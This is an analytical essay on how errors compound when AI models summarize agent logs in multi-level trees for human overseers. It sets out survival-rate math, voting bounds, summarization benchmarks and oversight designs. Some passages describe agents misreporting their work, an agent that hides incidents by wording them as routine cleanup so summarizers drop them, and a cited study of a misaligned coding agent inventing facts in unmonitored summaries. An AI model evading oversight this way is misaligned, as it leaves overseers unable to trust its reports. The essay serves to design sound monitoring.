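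None of this requires dishonesty. The agents' tests typically contained only seven or eight examples. If an agent keeps whichever version does best on so few, it will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance, or one whose faults the examples don't reveal. Across all the models, 65% of the builds reached a nearly perfect score on their own tests. These scores were meant to guide the agents, not to inform a user. Still, a poor test would badly mislead an overseer who read "quality up 17 points", even if the summaries at every level reported the number accurately.

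Some losses between agents closely resemble Williamson's garbled instructions. In one setup, a lead agent planned the work and a coding sub-agent saw only the lead's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the system's input and output fields were lost. A person might guess a field's meaning from a slightly wrong name, but software written for one name usually fails when given another. Srivastava and colleagues found that this problem affected weaker models more and did not affect the strongest. Better reporters can therefore remove part of the loss between ranks, at least when the job plainly requires the detail.

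Human hierarchies also have an advantage over AI ones, because their members differ in training, experience and interests. These differences distort reports, but they also mean that one person may notice what another missed. Several of Columbia's engineers were worried when their managers were not. Copies of one model are much more alike. If one copy considers a backup job routine, the others probably will too, even across four levels. Their agreement is weak evidence, as METR found when a second analyst repeated the first one's mistake in reviewing an attack.

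A company can keep every AI agent's full log, whereas much of the evidence in a human organization exists only in people's memories and conversations. This is a large advantage because it makes uncertainty absorption reversible. A reader who doubts "backups running" can go back to the log entry showing that nobody checked. The log helps little if the agent falsified it, or if the summary gives no one a reason to open it.

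Reports by AI are also easier to repeat. A team of engineers needs days to write up its work again for a different reader, and may resent the suggestion that its first report was slanted. A model can summarize the same logs again to answer a new question without either problem. METR's sweeps worked this way, and no human staff would have reread a thousand transcripts a dozen times. Repetition helps most when something differs between attempts, such as the question, the model or the part of the log it reads. Otherwise the second report is likely to leave out whatever the first did, for the same reason.

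## What error rate per level can trustworthy oversight tolerate?

The tolerable error rate depends on what has to reach the overseer, how many levels it has to pass through, and how much harm a miss would do. The company could still learn about the 60 skipped tests if its summarizers left out half of them, as long as it counted the mentions properly. For the backups, even a 2% loss at each level may be too much.

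### One line through four levels

Let r be the survival rate, and suppose that it is the same at every level and that the levels don't influence each other. Losses then multiply as in Williamson's formula for ranks in a firm, and a single-item fact gets through L levels with probability

r^L

| Survival rate per level | After 1 level | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
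| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 98% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.75% | 99.75% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

With a survival rate of 98% per level, the line about the backups has a 92% chance of reaching the top of the company's tree. If the logs contain five such facts, the chance that all five reach the top is only 67%. Giving one fact a 99% chance requires a survival rate of 0.99^(1/4), or 99.75% per level, which is one miss in 400. Giving all five a 99% chance of arriving together requires 99.95% per level.

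Under the same formula, four levels at 98% are about as good as two levels at 96%. If the company halves the number of levels, the loss at each level can therefore almost double before the result gets worse.

Whether 92% is enough depends on what the overseer wants to conclude from a report that mentions no trouble. Suppose the overseer thought beforehand that there was a chance q that some agent had left the backups off. If R is the chance that such a fact reaches the top, and the report never raises a false alarm, the chance after a silent report is

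q(1 − R) / [q(1 − R) + (1 − q)]

With q at 10% and R at 92%, the chance falls to 0.9%. If each level instead kept 89% of such facts, R would be 63% and the chance would fall only to 4%. The 89% is the rate at which facts persisted from one note to the next for one of Liu's models.

If losing the database would cost $1 million and checking the backups costs $100, a check is worth the money whenever the chance of trouble is above 1 in 10,000. The summaries would need a survival rate of about 99.98% per level to bring the chance below that. The sensible response is to check the backups regardless of the report, and to rely on the tree for problems that are cheaper to miss or harder to check.

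### Errors that summaries invent

The company's tree contains 1,111 summaries across four levels. If 4% of them contain an invented statement, about 44 are faulty, 40 of them at the lowest level. The overseer reads only the top summary. Each merge discards about nine-tenths of its input, so if invented statements are no more likely to survive than others, the top summary will contain 0.16 of them on average, with each level contributing a quarter of that.

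Inventions that look like serious incidents would survive more often, because summarizers that keep real incidents will keep invented ones too. Suppose a tenth of the inventions look like this and have a survival rate of 98%. About four would then reach the overseer, alongside the real report about the backups. Finding out which report is true would be a nuisance, but someone can do it by opening five logs. An invented reassurance, such as "backups running", gives nobody a reason to open a log. Oversight can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than false reassurances, and a combined error rate would be misleading.

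### When the answer is yes or no

Some questions have to be answered one way or the other, such as whether the backups are running. A summarizer can then reverse the answer instead of leaving it out. Let e be the chance of a reversal at each level, and p the chance that the answer is already wrong. The next answer is wrong if a wrong one passes unchanged or a right one is reversed:

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

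Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

p' − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

So each level multiplies the distance from a coin toss by 1 − 2e. For an answer that starts out correct, the chance of error after L levels is

[1 − (1 − 2e)^L] / 2

When e is 5%, the error after four levels is about 17%. That is slightly less than the 18.5% chance of at least one reversal, because two reversals cancel out. After ten levels the error is 33%, and it approaches 50% as more levels are added.

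The mathematician von Neumann derived this decay for a memory cell that has to keep repeating a signal, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956). He thought the main danger was irrelevance rather than falsehood, meaning that after enough steps the cell's output has nothing to do with the signal stored in it. An overseer would have trouble noticing this, because a summary that reads "backups running" looks the same whether or not it still depends on the state of the backups.

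### Why later levels can't repair the loss

If someone summarizes a log and someone else writes a second summary from the first one alone, the second can't contain more information about the log than the first. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. The second summary may be clearer or better organized, and so more useful to a reader, but its writer can't recover information about the log that the first one lost.

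In the yes-or-no case, a perfectly reliable answer carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely at the start. If each level has a 5% chance of reversing the answer, 0.71 bits are left after one level, 0.43 after three and 0.34 after four. Replacing the fourth summarizer with a flawless one would leave the overseer with 0.43 bits, because its input contains no more than that.

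The theorem has limits. It allows for steps that lose nothing, such as making an exact copy. It also treats all information alike, so a summary could preserve a great deal of information about log 437 and still omit the backups. And it applies only while the summarizer sees nothing else from the source. If a model at level 3 opens log 437, or finds the missing backup in log 512, it gets information that didn't come through the summaries. Its general knowledge that backup jobs usually restart doesn't count, because that reveals nothing about what happened on this server.

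### How voting stops the decay

Several separate summaries of the same log can together contain more information than any one of them. Von Neumann used this to keep errors from growing. Suppose three summarizers answer the question separately, each with probability p of being wrong, and another model reports the majority answer. At least two of the three are wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

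The model that reports the majority can itself slip, with probability e. The new answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the model reports it correctly, or if the majority is right and the model slips. Together these give

p' = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

The table compares this with a single chain when e is 5% at every level, including the first reading of the log.

| Levels | Error with one copy | Error with three-way votes |
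|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 43.9% | 5.9% |

With votes, the error levels off, and further levels do no more damage. Setting p' equal to p gives the level at which it settles:

½ [1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))]

The error settles below ½ only if e is less than 1/6, or about 17%. Above that, the models that count the votes add errors faster than voting removes them, and the answer decays to no better than a coin toss, as before. Just below the threshold, the result is stable but not much use. The error settles at 15% when e is 10%, and at 31% when e is 15%.

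Later work confirmed that von Neumann's threshold is exact. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that 1/6 is the limit on the error rate per part in any tree-shaped network of three-input parts. They then derived the limit for larger odd numbers of inputs. It is about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven, so votes with more inputs can tolerate higher error rates.

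These thresholds assume that the votes are independent at every level, which requires many more summaries. In the company's tree, the top model would need three separate versions of each level 3 summary, each of those would need its own three versions of the level 2 summaries, and so on down. That makes 27 separate summaries of every log and about 28,000 summaries in all, 25 times as many as before. Von Neumann called this kind of construction impractical because the number of parts roughly triples with each added step. Gács (1986) similarly concluded from later work that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it, and that reliable computing with unreliable parts takes massive parallelism.

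Even with perfect votes below it, the last model errs 5% of the time, so the final error can't fall below that. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying every message on a bundle of lines and never reducing it to one. The company could use a modest version of this by having an overseer read three independent top reports and take the majority answer. If each report is wrong 5.9% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and the reading takes 12 minutes instead of four.

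A more basic difficulty is that voting helps only when all the inputs should give the same answer, and most merges combine inputs that report different things. A model that merges ten different logs usually has only one source for each fact, so it has nothing to check that fact against. It may also have to combine facts, as in "all three database moves finished safely". If each of the three underlying statements is wrong with probability p, von Neumann's general upper bound on the error of the combined statement is e + 3p, which grows with every level. His full construction alternates steps that combine information with steps that vote, and it works only if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time. To keep the final error at 2%, each part may fail only 0.41% of the time. He didn't regard 0.73% as a fundamental limit, but a summary tree has to combine information too, so a designer shouldn't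 take 1/6 as a safe target.

### Why a pattern can survive worse summaries

Suppose each first-level summary has only a 50% chance of mentioning a skipped test, independently of the others. If each level kept a detail at that rate, the line about the backups would have a 6% chance of reaching the top. But if software counts the mentions of skipped tests in all 1,000 first-level summaries, it will find about 30, and almost certainly between 20 and 40. The chance that it finds none is less than one in a billion billion. If the company knows that its summarizers mention half of the skipped tests, it can double the count to estimate the true number.

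Invented mentions can do more harm to the count. Suppose 4% of the summaries also report a skipped test that never happened, which is a pessimistic rate for one particular invention. The count then rises to about 68. The company can still recover the true share of agents with

true share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

where f is the rate of false mentions. Here that gives (0.068 − 0.04)/(0.5 − 0.04), or 6%, which is right. But the company has to know f. If f were really 6.8%, the count would be the same even if no agent had skipped a test.

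The company's tree has no such counter, so its merging models have to detect the pattern themselves. Suppose a merging model mentions skipped tests only if at least two of its ten inputs do, a reasonable rule for something so minor. If all 60 first-level summaries mention their skipped test, and the 60 are scattered at random, about 12 of the 100 level 2 summaries will mention skipped tests, and so will about three of the ten at level 3. The top report will mention them 89% of the time. If only half of the 60 mention the test at the first level, that falls to 7%. The rule can preserve a pattern, but it would always remove a single-item fact, such as the one about the backups, because no merging model ever receives two inputs that mention it.

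Patterns also reliably survive summarization only if the omissions are independent. A survival rate of 50% could mean that the summarizing model has an even chance of deciding that skipped tests are worth mentioning, and then applies that decision to every log. The average count is unchanged, but the actual count will be either 60 or zero. Copies of one model working from one prompt are probably closer to this case than to 60 independent decisions. Some patterns are even harder to preserve because no single log contains anything that looks like an instance of them. Liu's agents lost rules that no single life revealed.

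### Where the assumptions fail

Von Neumann assumed for simplicity that faults are independent, though he acknowledged that real faults depend on one another and on the state of the machine. This assumption can fail in several ways in a summary tree, not all of them harmful.

Dependence between levels may help a single-item fact survive. If one model works at every level and considers a switched-off backup job important at level 1, it will probably do so at level 2. The fact's exact chance of reaching the top is the survival rate at level 1, times the rate at level 2 for facts that survived level 1, and so on. These rates could be higher than the average over all facts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that reason in many steps. Its limit on accuracy uses only the error rate after a correct history, so it holds however strongly the steps depend on each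 other. In the reasoning it examined, errors followed 3.1% of correct steps and 8.9% of incorrect ones. Although a lost fact can't be lost again, one mistake may likewise make a summary harder to work from and lead to others.

Shared blind spots make a majority vote among summarizers less reliable. If three summarizers are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If half of each one's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong 2.7% of the time. If all the errors are common, it is wrong 5% of the time, so the two extra summaries do not improve accuracy.

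Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but perhaps not by much. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from different developers wrote in much the same style, with a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than people used, and they followed the order of the source more closely. The researchers suspect that similar designs or training are the cause. This doesn't prove that the models omit the same facts, but it is a reason to test them before counting three models as three independent votes.

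An average survival rate can also hide a group of fragile facts. Suppose 90% of important facts have a survival rate of 99.9% and the other 10% have a rate of 81%. The average is 98%, as in the first example. After four levels, 94% of all the facts arrive, slightly more than the earlier 92%, but only 43% of the fragile ones do. Such differences are realistic, since in the compaction studies, rules about how to work were lost about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. If one-off incidents in routine maintenance belong to the fragile group, we can learn almost nothing about the backups from the overall average.

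There is little reason to expect every level to keep the same share of serious incidents. An incident's chance of reaching the top is the product of the shares kept at each level, so it can't exceed the lowest of them. If one of four merges keeps only 80% of serious incidents, the overseer sees only 80% even when the other three keep everything they receive.

Some evidence from a different task suggests that upper levels are harder. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI agents sort 36 to 60 scattered records into folders and subfolders. They tested nine models, each with five sets of tools, on meeting notes, software issues and design proposals. In all three kinds of material, the agents made more errors in the upper level of folders than in the lower one. With design proposals, nearly half of the outputs that the researchers analyzed by level kept every proposal in one piece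 but filed some under the wrong group. The best system, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 83.2 out of 100. The agents didn't have to shorten anything, so these aren't error rates for summaries, but they are a reason not to measure r on single logs and use the result for merges.

An agent that wants to hide something is a different problem, because it can deliberately choose wording that summarizers tend to drop. Suppose summarizers keep 98% of serious lines on average, but only 60% of those that sound like routine cleanup. An honest agent might use such wording occasionally, but a dishonest one would use it every time, and only 13% of its incidents would reach the top. The company therefore has to base its calculation on the lowest survival rate the agent can find, and voting won't help if all three summarizers drop the same wording. Agents may also be able to tamper with the summaries directly.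 *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* cites a red-teaming study in which a misaligned coding agent could make up facts in its compaction summaries because nobody monitored them.

### How current summarizers compare

For a 99% chance of hearing about the backups, the company needs summarizers that lose at most 0.25% of such facts per level. Error rates on benchmarks of single summaries are far higher, but most of these benchmarks measure something other than how often summaries lose such facts.

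Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting invented content, had models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and used its own detection model to check each summary for unsupported material. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of summaries with unsupported material, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%, so the stronger models of late 2025 weren't the most faithful. The rates were higher for longer and more complex articles, which is discouraging for agent logs. Vectara counts only inventions, so a summary that left out an article's most important fact could still get a perfect score.

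Results also depend heavily on what the researchers count as an error. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives Llama 3.3 70B an invention rate of 16.4%. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked 192 of the same model's summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and found at least one content error in 70.3% of them, not counting omissions. The two studies used different texts and different standards. *DIAL-SUMMER* also counted swapped speakers, events in the wrong order and explanations that the summarizer had added.

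In 20.8% of the summaries, the model presented something a speaker had said as a fact. For example, a summary might state that an assistant looked up a recipe when the assistant only said it was looking one up. Ramnath and colleagues treat this category of error as harmless in casual conversation but serious when the stakes are high. It matters a great deal for overseeing agents, because a summary of an agent's log could turn "the agent reported that the tests passed" into "the tests passed".

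The same study shows that a benchmark figure can be misleading when read as a survival rate. In 29.7% of the summaries, the model failed to mention at least one turn of the conversation, usually just one. That is far above a target of 0.25%, but it is a rate per summary, not per turn. In a ten-turn conversation, each turn would have about a 97% chance of being mentioned, which falls to 89% over four levels. Even that wouldn't be the survival rate of an important fact, because the annotators counted every turn except greetings, and the skipped turns might be trivial or important. Most of them came from the middle of the conversation.

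The gap between omissions and losses is even wider in real coding work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared agents' final messages with logs of 5,851 sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven, but agents read and edit many files that nobody needs to hear about. Only 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The 91% omission rate covers all actions, so it doesn't show how often the agents mentioned the ones that matched.

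Benchmarks that rely on AI judges have a further problem, because the judges can miss errors. In that study, a person and an AI model each checked 99 claims from the agents' messages against the logs. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's error rate. Ramnath and colleagues tested whether stronger models could tell which summaries contained content errors. Using the study's own definitions, GPT-5 scored 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 was better at noticing missing turns, scoring 83%.

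People's ratings of whole summaries don't supply the missing number either, including the 98% for completeness that Sumers and colleagues reported for Anthropic's monitoring. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which covers newer models than the other benchmarks, people ranked the human summary above a model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for information and faithfulness on a five-point scale, although they found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. So models' summaries can still improve, but a difference in ratings can't be used as r in r^L.

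The closest estimate of a survival rate comes from tests in which questions are asked after the summary is finished. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) reports that an AI system with access only to summaries of long conversations failed on 378 of 1,540 questions, or 24.5%. In 41.3% of the failures, or about 10% of all questions, the summary lacked the information. In others, the summary was too general, for example replacing "Sweden" with "her home country". As in the company's tree, the summarizer didn't know the questions in advance. However, the questions weren't about serious incidents, and a model told to look for incidents might keep more of them.

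If the company's summarizers also lost 10% of important facts at each level, that would be 40 times the loss it can tolerate. The line about the backups would have a 66% chance of reaching the top. An overseer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that some agent had left the backups off should still put the chance at nearly 4% after reading a report that didn't mention them.

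## Which designs stop errors from compounding?

If each level of the company's tree passes on 98% of serious incidents, about 8% never reach the top. The losses compound because each level works only from what the level below passed on. The company could give each level access to the logs, use fewer levels, send the most serious items up unsummarized, run several trees, or let the overseer query the logs directly. Some of these designs help much more with the backups than with the skipped tests.

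### Go back to the logs at every level

An upper-level summarizer could work from the logs as well as from the summaries below it. Liu's strongest agents recovered most of their loss this way, and Ou and Lapata saw a modest gain when they added source passages when merging summaries. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

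The company's record is too big for that. Even the ten logs behind one level 2 summary don't fit into a million-token context window.

Checking a summary against the logs is easier than writing it from them. If each statement in the top report cites a log, a checker can compare the two. This would catch "backups running", because log 437 shows that nobody checked them. It can't catch an omission, since there is no statement to look up. Chen and colleagues say the usual automatic measures of summary quality also miss omissions. An omission doesn't contradict the source, and those measures treat every fact in the source as equally important.

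A check for omissions has to start from the logs. A model could read each log, write down the most serious thing in it, and look for that in the top report. Suppose this check catches 98% of incidents, whether or not the tree loses them. The overseer would then miss 2% of the 8% that the tree loses, or about 0.16% of all incidents. The check requires reading all the logs a second time.

The model should decide what is serious before it sees the report, or the report may influence its choice. Chen and colleagues' *Slipstream* system has this kind of independence because its judge compares each compaction summary with steps the agent took while working from its full history. On a set of coding tasks, a small Qwen model succeeded 20% to 23% of the time with ordinary compaction and 29% to 31% with *Slipstream*. Running the summarizer in parallel without the judge didn't raise the success rate,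 so the gain came from the check. Judges with two or three billion parameters kept most of the gain.

An overseer has no "next steps" to compare a report with and would have to use a list of serious events instead. The check would still miss any event that neither the summarizers nor the checker considered serious, and there may be many such events if the same model both summarizes and checks.

### Use fewer levels

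With two levels instead of four, the company would miss 4% of incidents instead of 8%, but only if each level still kept 98% while compressing much more. Another way to shorten the chain is to let a model query the original record directly. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text as a variable in a programming environment. The top model receives only the text's length, a short sample and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to other models with a question. Their answers are stored in new variables, so code can count or join the answers without any model having to rewrite them.

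The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5 on four kinds of task. In the recursive system, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the questions about individual pieces.

| Method | Questions about code, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | Questions across 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens | Labeling and counting entries, 131,000 tokens | Finding pairs of entries, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
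| Repeated compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and calls to other models | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The comparison with compaction is a little unfair, because the compaction summaries came from GPT-5-nano, an even weaker model used to save money. An ordinary coding agent also scored 94 on the document questions when it could open the documents as a file. So access to the record seems to matter more than recursion for finding a few facts. Calls to other models helped most when the answer depended on nearly every entry, as a count of skipped tests does.

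*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) replaced the simple model calls with full agents that have their own tools. A parent agent writes a script that starts many sub-agents, each of which reads one or more entries and saves its result in a fixed format. A program then combines the results. With GPT-5, this design scored 81.4% on a broader version of the counting test. Earlier work had measured 59.2% for GPT-5 reading everything at once, 64.4% for a recursive language model and 71.8% for a coding agent.

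The company could use the same method to check each of its 1,000 logs for a skipped test, and have a program count the logs that have one. The system scored 69% on counts, one of its weaker results, but an answer that was off by one lost a quarter of the credit. If 60 agents had skipped a test and an overseer was told 58, the overseer would reach the same conclusion.

More worryingly, the parent agent sometimes answered without starting any sub-agents, mostly on longer texts. The overseer couldn't tell this from the answer, so the company's software should also report how many logs the models opened.

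Extra layers of recursion can bring the compounding back. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 generally did better when the models it called could call others in turn. Qwen3-Coder often did worse, because it made more programming errors and passed them on. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 the simple job of finding one planted item in a long text. The model succeeded 100% of the time when it read the text directly, 85% with one layer of recursion and 70% with two, while the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one failure, the model was asked for the "magic numbers" in the text and instead listed the magic numbers from nuclear physics. The percentages come from only 20 attempts each.

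In all these experiments, the model knew the question before it opened the text. That suits the case of the skipped tests, once somebody suspects that tests were skipped. To catch the problem with the backups, the model would need a question broad enough to cover problems nobody had thought of, such as "did this agent leave anything switched off?"

### Send some items up unsummarized

Incidents can bypass the tree of summaries. A separate model can read each log, pick out anything on a list of reportable incidents, and copy the exact lines along with the log's number. Software then delivers them to the overseer unchanged. Only the first step can lose an incident, so a 99% chance of it reaching the overseer requires that step to catch 99% of incidents. With four successive summaries, each would have to preserve 99.75% of the incidents it received.

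The small model that Wang and colleagues used to extract users' rules found 90% to 95% of them, depending on the kind of history. An extractor that did no better with incidents would miss about as many as the tree does. It would still be useful, because an incident would go unreported only if both the extractor and the tree missed it. Extraction took at most 13 seconds per 100,000-token history in those tests, but the model read only the user's messages. The company's extractor would have to read all 100 million words.

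The overseer's attention limits this design. If the extractor flags one log in 50 and each item takes 50 words, the overseer has another four minutes of reading. If it flags one log in ten, that becomes 21 minutes. Somebody would then want to summarize the list, which would put the incidents back into a tree of summaries. A better option is to have software group identical items, so that 60 skipped tests take up one line with a count and links to the logs.

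The list also works only if it describes the incident. An entry such as "turned off a backup" is easy to write, but a broader one such as "made a change and never confirmed that it was reversed" would cover many more problems and raise many more false alarms.

### Run more than one tree

If each tree misses 7.8% of incidents, two independent trees together miss only 0.6%. But some incidents may look unimportant to every summarizer the company could use. The next table shows what happens if 3% of incidents are of this kind and the trees are otherwise independent.

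| Trees | Missed by all, if fully independent | Missed by all, with a 3% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 3.01% |

The third tree adds almost nothing in the last column. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the equivalent limit for voting models the *shared-error floor*, meaning the chance that they all give the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect.

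A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how quickly extra voters lose their value. Suppose N voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N correlated voters are worth about as much as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between voters. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The formula gives that number when ρ is about 0.39, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

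Choosing models from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs of judges in that study each combined two model families, such as Claude and Gemini. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Panels that mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones did best. These studies tested judges that choose between given answers, so summarizers might overlap more or less in what they leave out.

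The company shouldn't take a majority vote on incidents. If one tree reports that the backups are off and two don't mention them, somebody should open log 437. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't be used to tell which one. An overseer often can tell, because a report of an incident points to a log that somebody can read. However, the false alarms from every tree add up too.

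Besides using different models, trees can group logs differently or summarize different parts of them. A second tree could group logs by the server the agents worked on, which might put log 437 with log 512, where the missing backup is mentioned. It could also use only the commands and results, leaving out the agents' explanations, which might make its summaries less charitable.

The company can reduce the extra reading by having both versions share the first level and repeating only the merges. Almost all the reading happens at the first level, so repeating the merges adds only about 1%. If the two sets of merges fail independently, the company misses 2.3% of incidents instead of 7.8%, and most of the incidents it still misses are lost at the shared first level.

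### When voting makes unreliable helpers reliable

A system that combines ten helpers' answers, each with a 1% chance of being bad, has about a 10% chance of a bad result. In 2016, Paul Christiano, who helped develop iterated amplification, proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most popular. If each copy has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance that two or more are bad is only about 3ε². With one bad copy, the outcome depends on whether the two good ones can recognize each other's proposals.

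Christiano noted that making AI more reliable by having copies vote is harder than ordinary redundant computing, where all the working parts give the same answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If good copies can't tell good answers from bad, no vote can reduce the error rate below 1%. Summaries have the same problem because a log has many acceptable summaries, and two good ones will rarely match.

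The scheme also assumes that failures are random. If a copy fails more often than not on a particular question, voting makes failure more likely. Suppose each summarizer has a 60% chance of leaving out the backups. A majority of three then leaves them out 65% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the three mentions them is 78%, which is another reason to follow up every report.

Voting can work extremely well when these problems are absent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose each move from the current position, the previous move and a written strategy. The system kept asking until one answer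 was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the winning answer is right with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

If single answers are wrong 1% of the time, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in 970,000. The chance of completing the puzzle without an error is then 34%. A lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong less than 1% of the time, and a lead of three was enough to complete the puzzle without an error.

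Each move had one right answer, so correct answers matched exactly. The errors were also mostly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. Some errors were still shared, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

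Deciding which log line the overseer most needs to see has none of these advantages. The decision has no exact answer to match, nobody can measure the error rate by checking a rule, and copies of a model will probably classify the same events as routine. The company can still use voting on narrower questions, such as "did the agent run a command that disables a backup?" or "does the log show that the backups restarted?" But someone still has to choose those questions, and voting on the answers can't correct a poor choice.

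### Let the overseer ask questions

An overseer who reads "storage maintenance finished" could ask whether every backup is running and request the log entries that prove it. The models would then search the logs for the answer. This avoids the main weakness of the summaries, which is that their writers had to guess what the overseer would need. It also reduces the damage from a bad summary, because the overseer can still ask for what it left out.

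The logs have to remain searchable by models. *Recursa* (2026) describes an agent system that adds every event to a permanent log and never overwrites anything. When older records leave the model's working context, an index in that context still lists their addresses. In one example, an agent searches the log with code and retrieves only the contract clause it needs. The company could build a similar index into its summaries, so that each line of the top report leads back to the log entries behind it.

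Asking about the backups is cheap compared with losing a database, even with a stronger model or closer reading. Zhang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5-mini could read 6 to 11 million tokens for $1.50 to $2.75. At that price, reading all the company's logs once would cost about $33, plus the cost of writing the answers. Stronger models and closer reading can cost far more, and METR's investigation used about $300 of credits per transcript.

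The models can also read less by searching for keywords first. That can bring omissions back, because a search for "backup" would miss a log in which the agent wrote only "turned off the nightly".

Asking questions won't catch problems that nobody thinks to ask about, though the company can keep a standing list of questions and add to it after every incident. A detailed answer about many logs is also a new summary, with the same risks as any other. If log 437 is false, an answer based on it will be false too, so to check the backups it's best to query the backup server directly.

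### The designs applied to the two examples

The next table compares the designs, assuming that every step keeps 98% of serious incidents and that separate attempts fail independently. Real miss rates would be higher because of shared blind spots.

| Design | Chance of missing the backups | Effect on the skipped tests | Text the models read, compared with one tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-level tree | 7.8% | Pattern usually lost | 1 |
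| Tree, with each log checked against the top report | 0.16% | Little help, since each check covers one log | 2 |
| Two-level tree | 4% | Some help, since each merge covers more logs | 1 |
| Tree and a separate channel | 0.16% | Good count, if the list includes skipped tests | 2 |
| Two trees | 0.6% | Little help, unless the second groups logs differently | 2 |
| Two trees with a shared first level | 2.3% | Little help, unless the second groups logs differently | 1.01 |
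| Tree and a question put to every log | 0.16% if someone asks about backups | Good count, if someone asks about tests | 2 |

No design solves both problems unless somebody names the skipped tests in advance. A sensible company would combine a few of them. The separate channel could carry known kinds of serious incident, and a program could count minor shortcuts that the first-level summarizers record in a fixed format. A model would then check each log against the top report for serious events that weren't on anyone's list. Doing all three while a model has the log open would avoid most of the extra reading but make the three methods' mistakes less independent.

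### Count how many planted facts arrive

These miss rates depend on a survival rate that nobody has measured for serious incidents in agent logs. The company can measure its own rate by adding known incidents to logs, running the summarizers, and counting how often the top report states the incidents correctly. This tests all four levels together, so the company doesn't have to assume that they fail independently.

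Suppose the true miss rate is m. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

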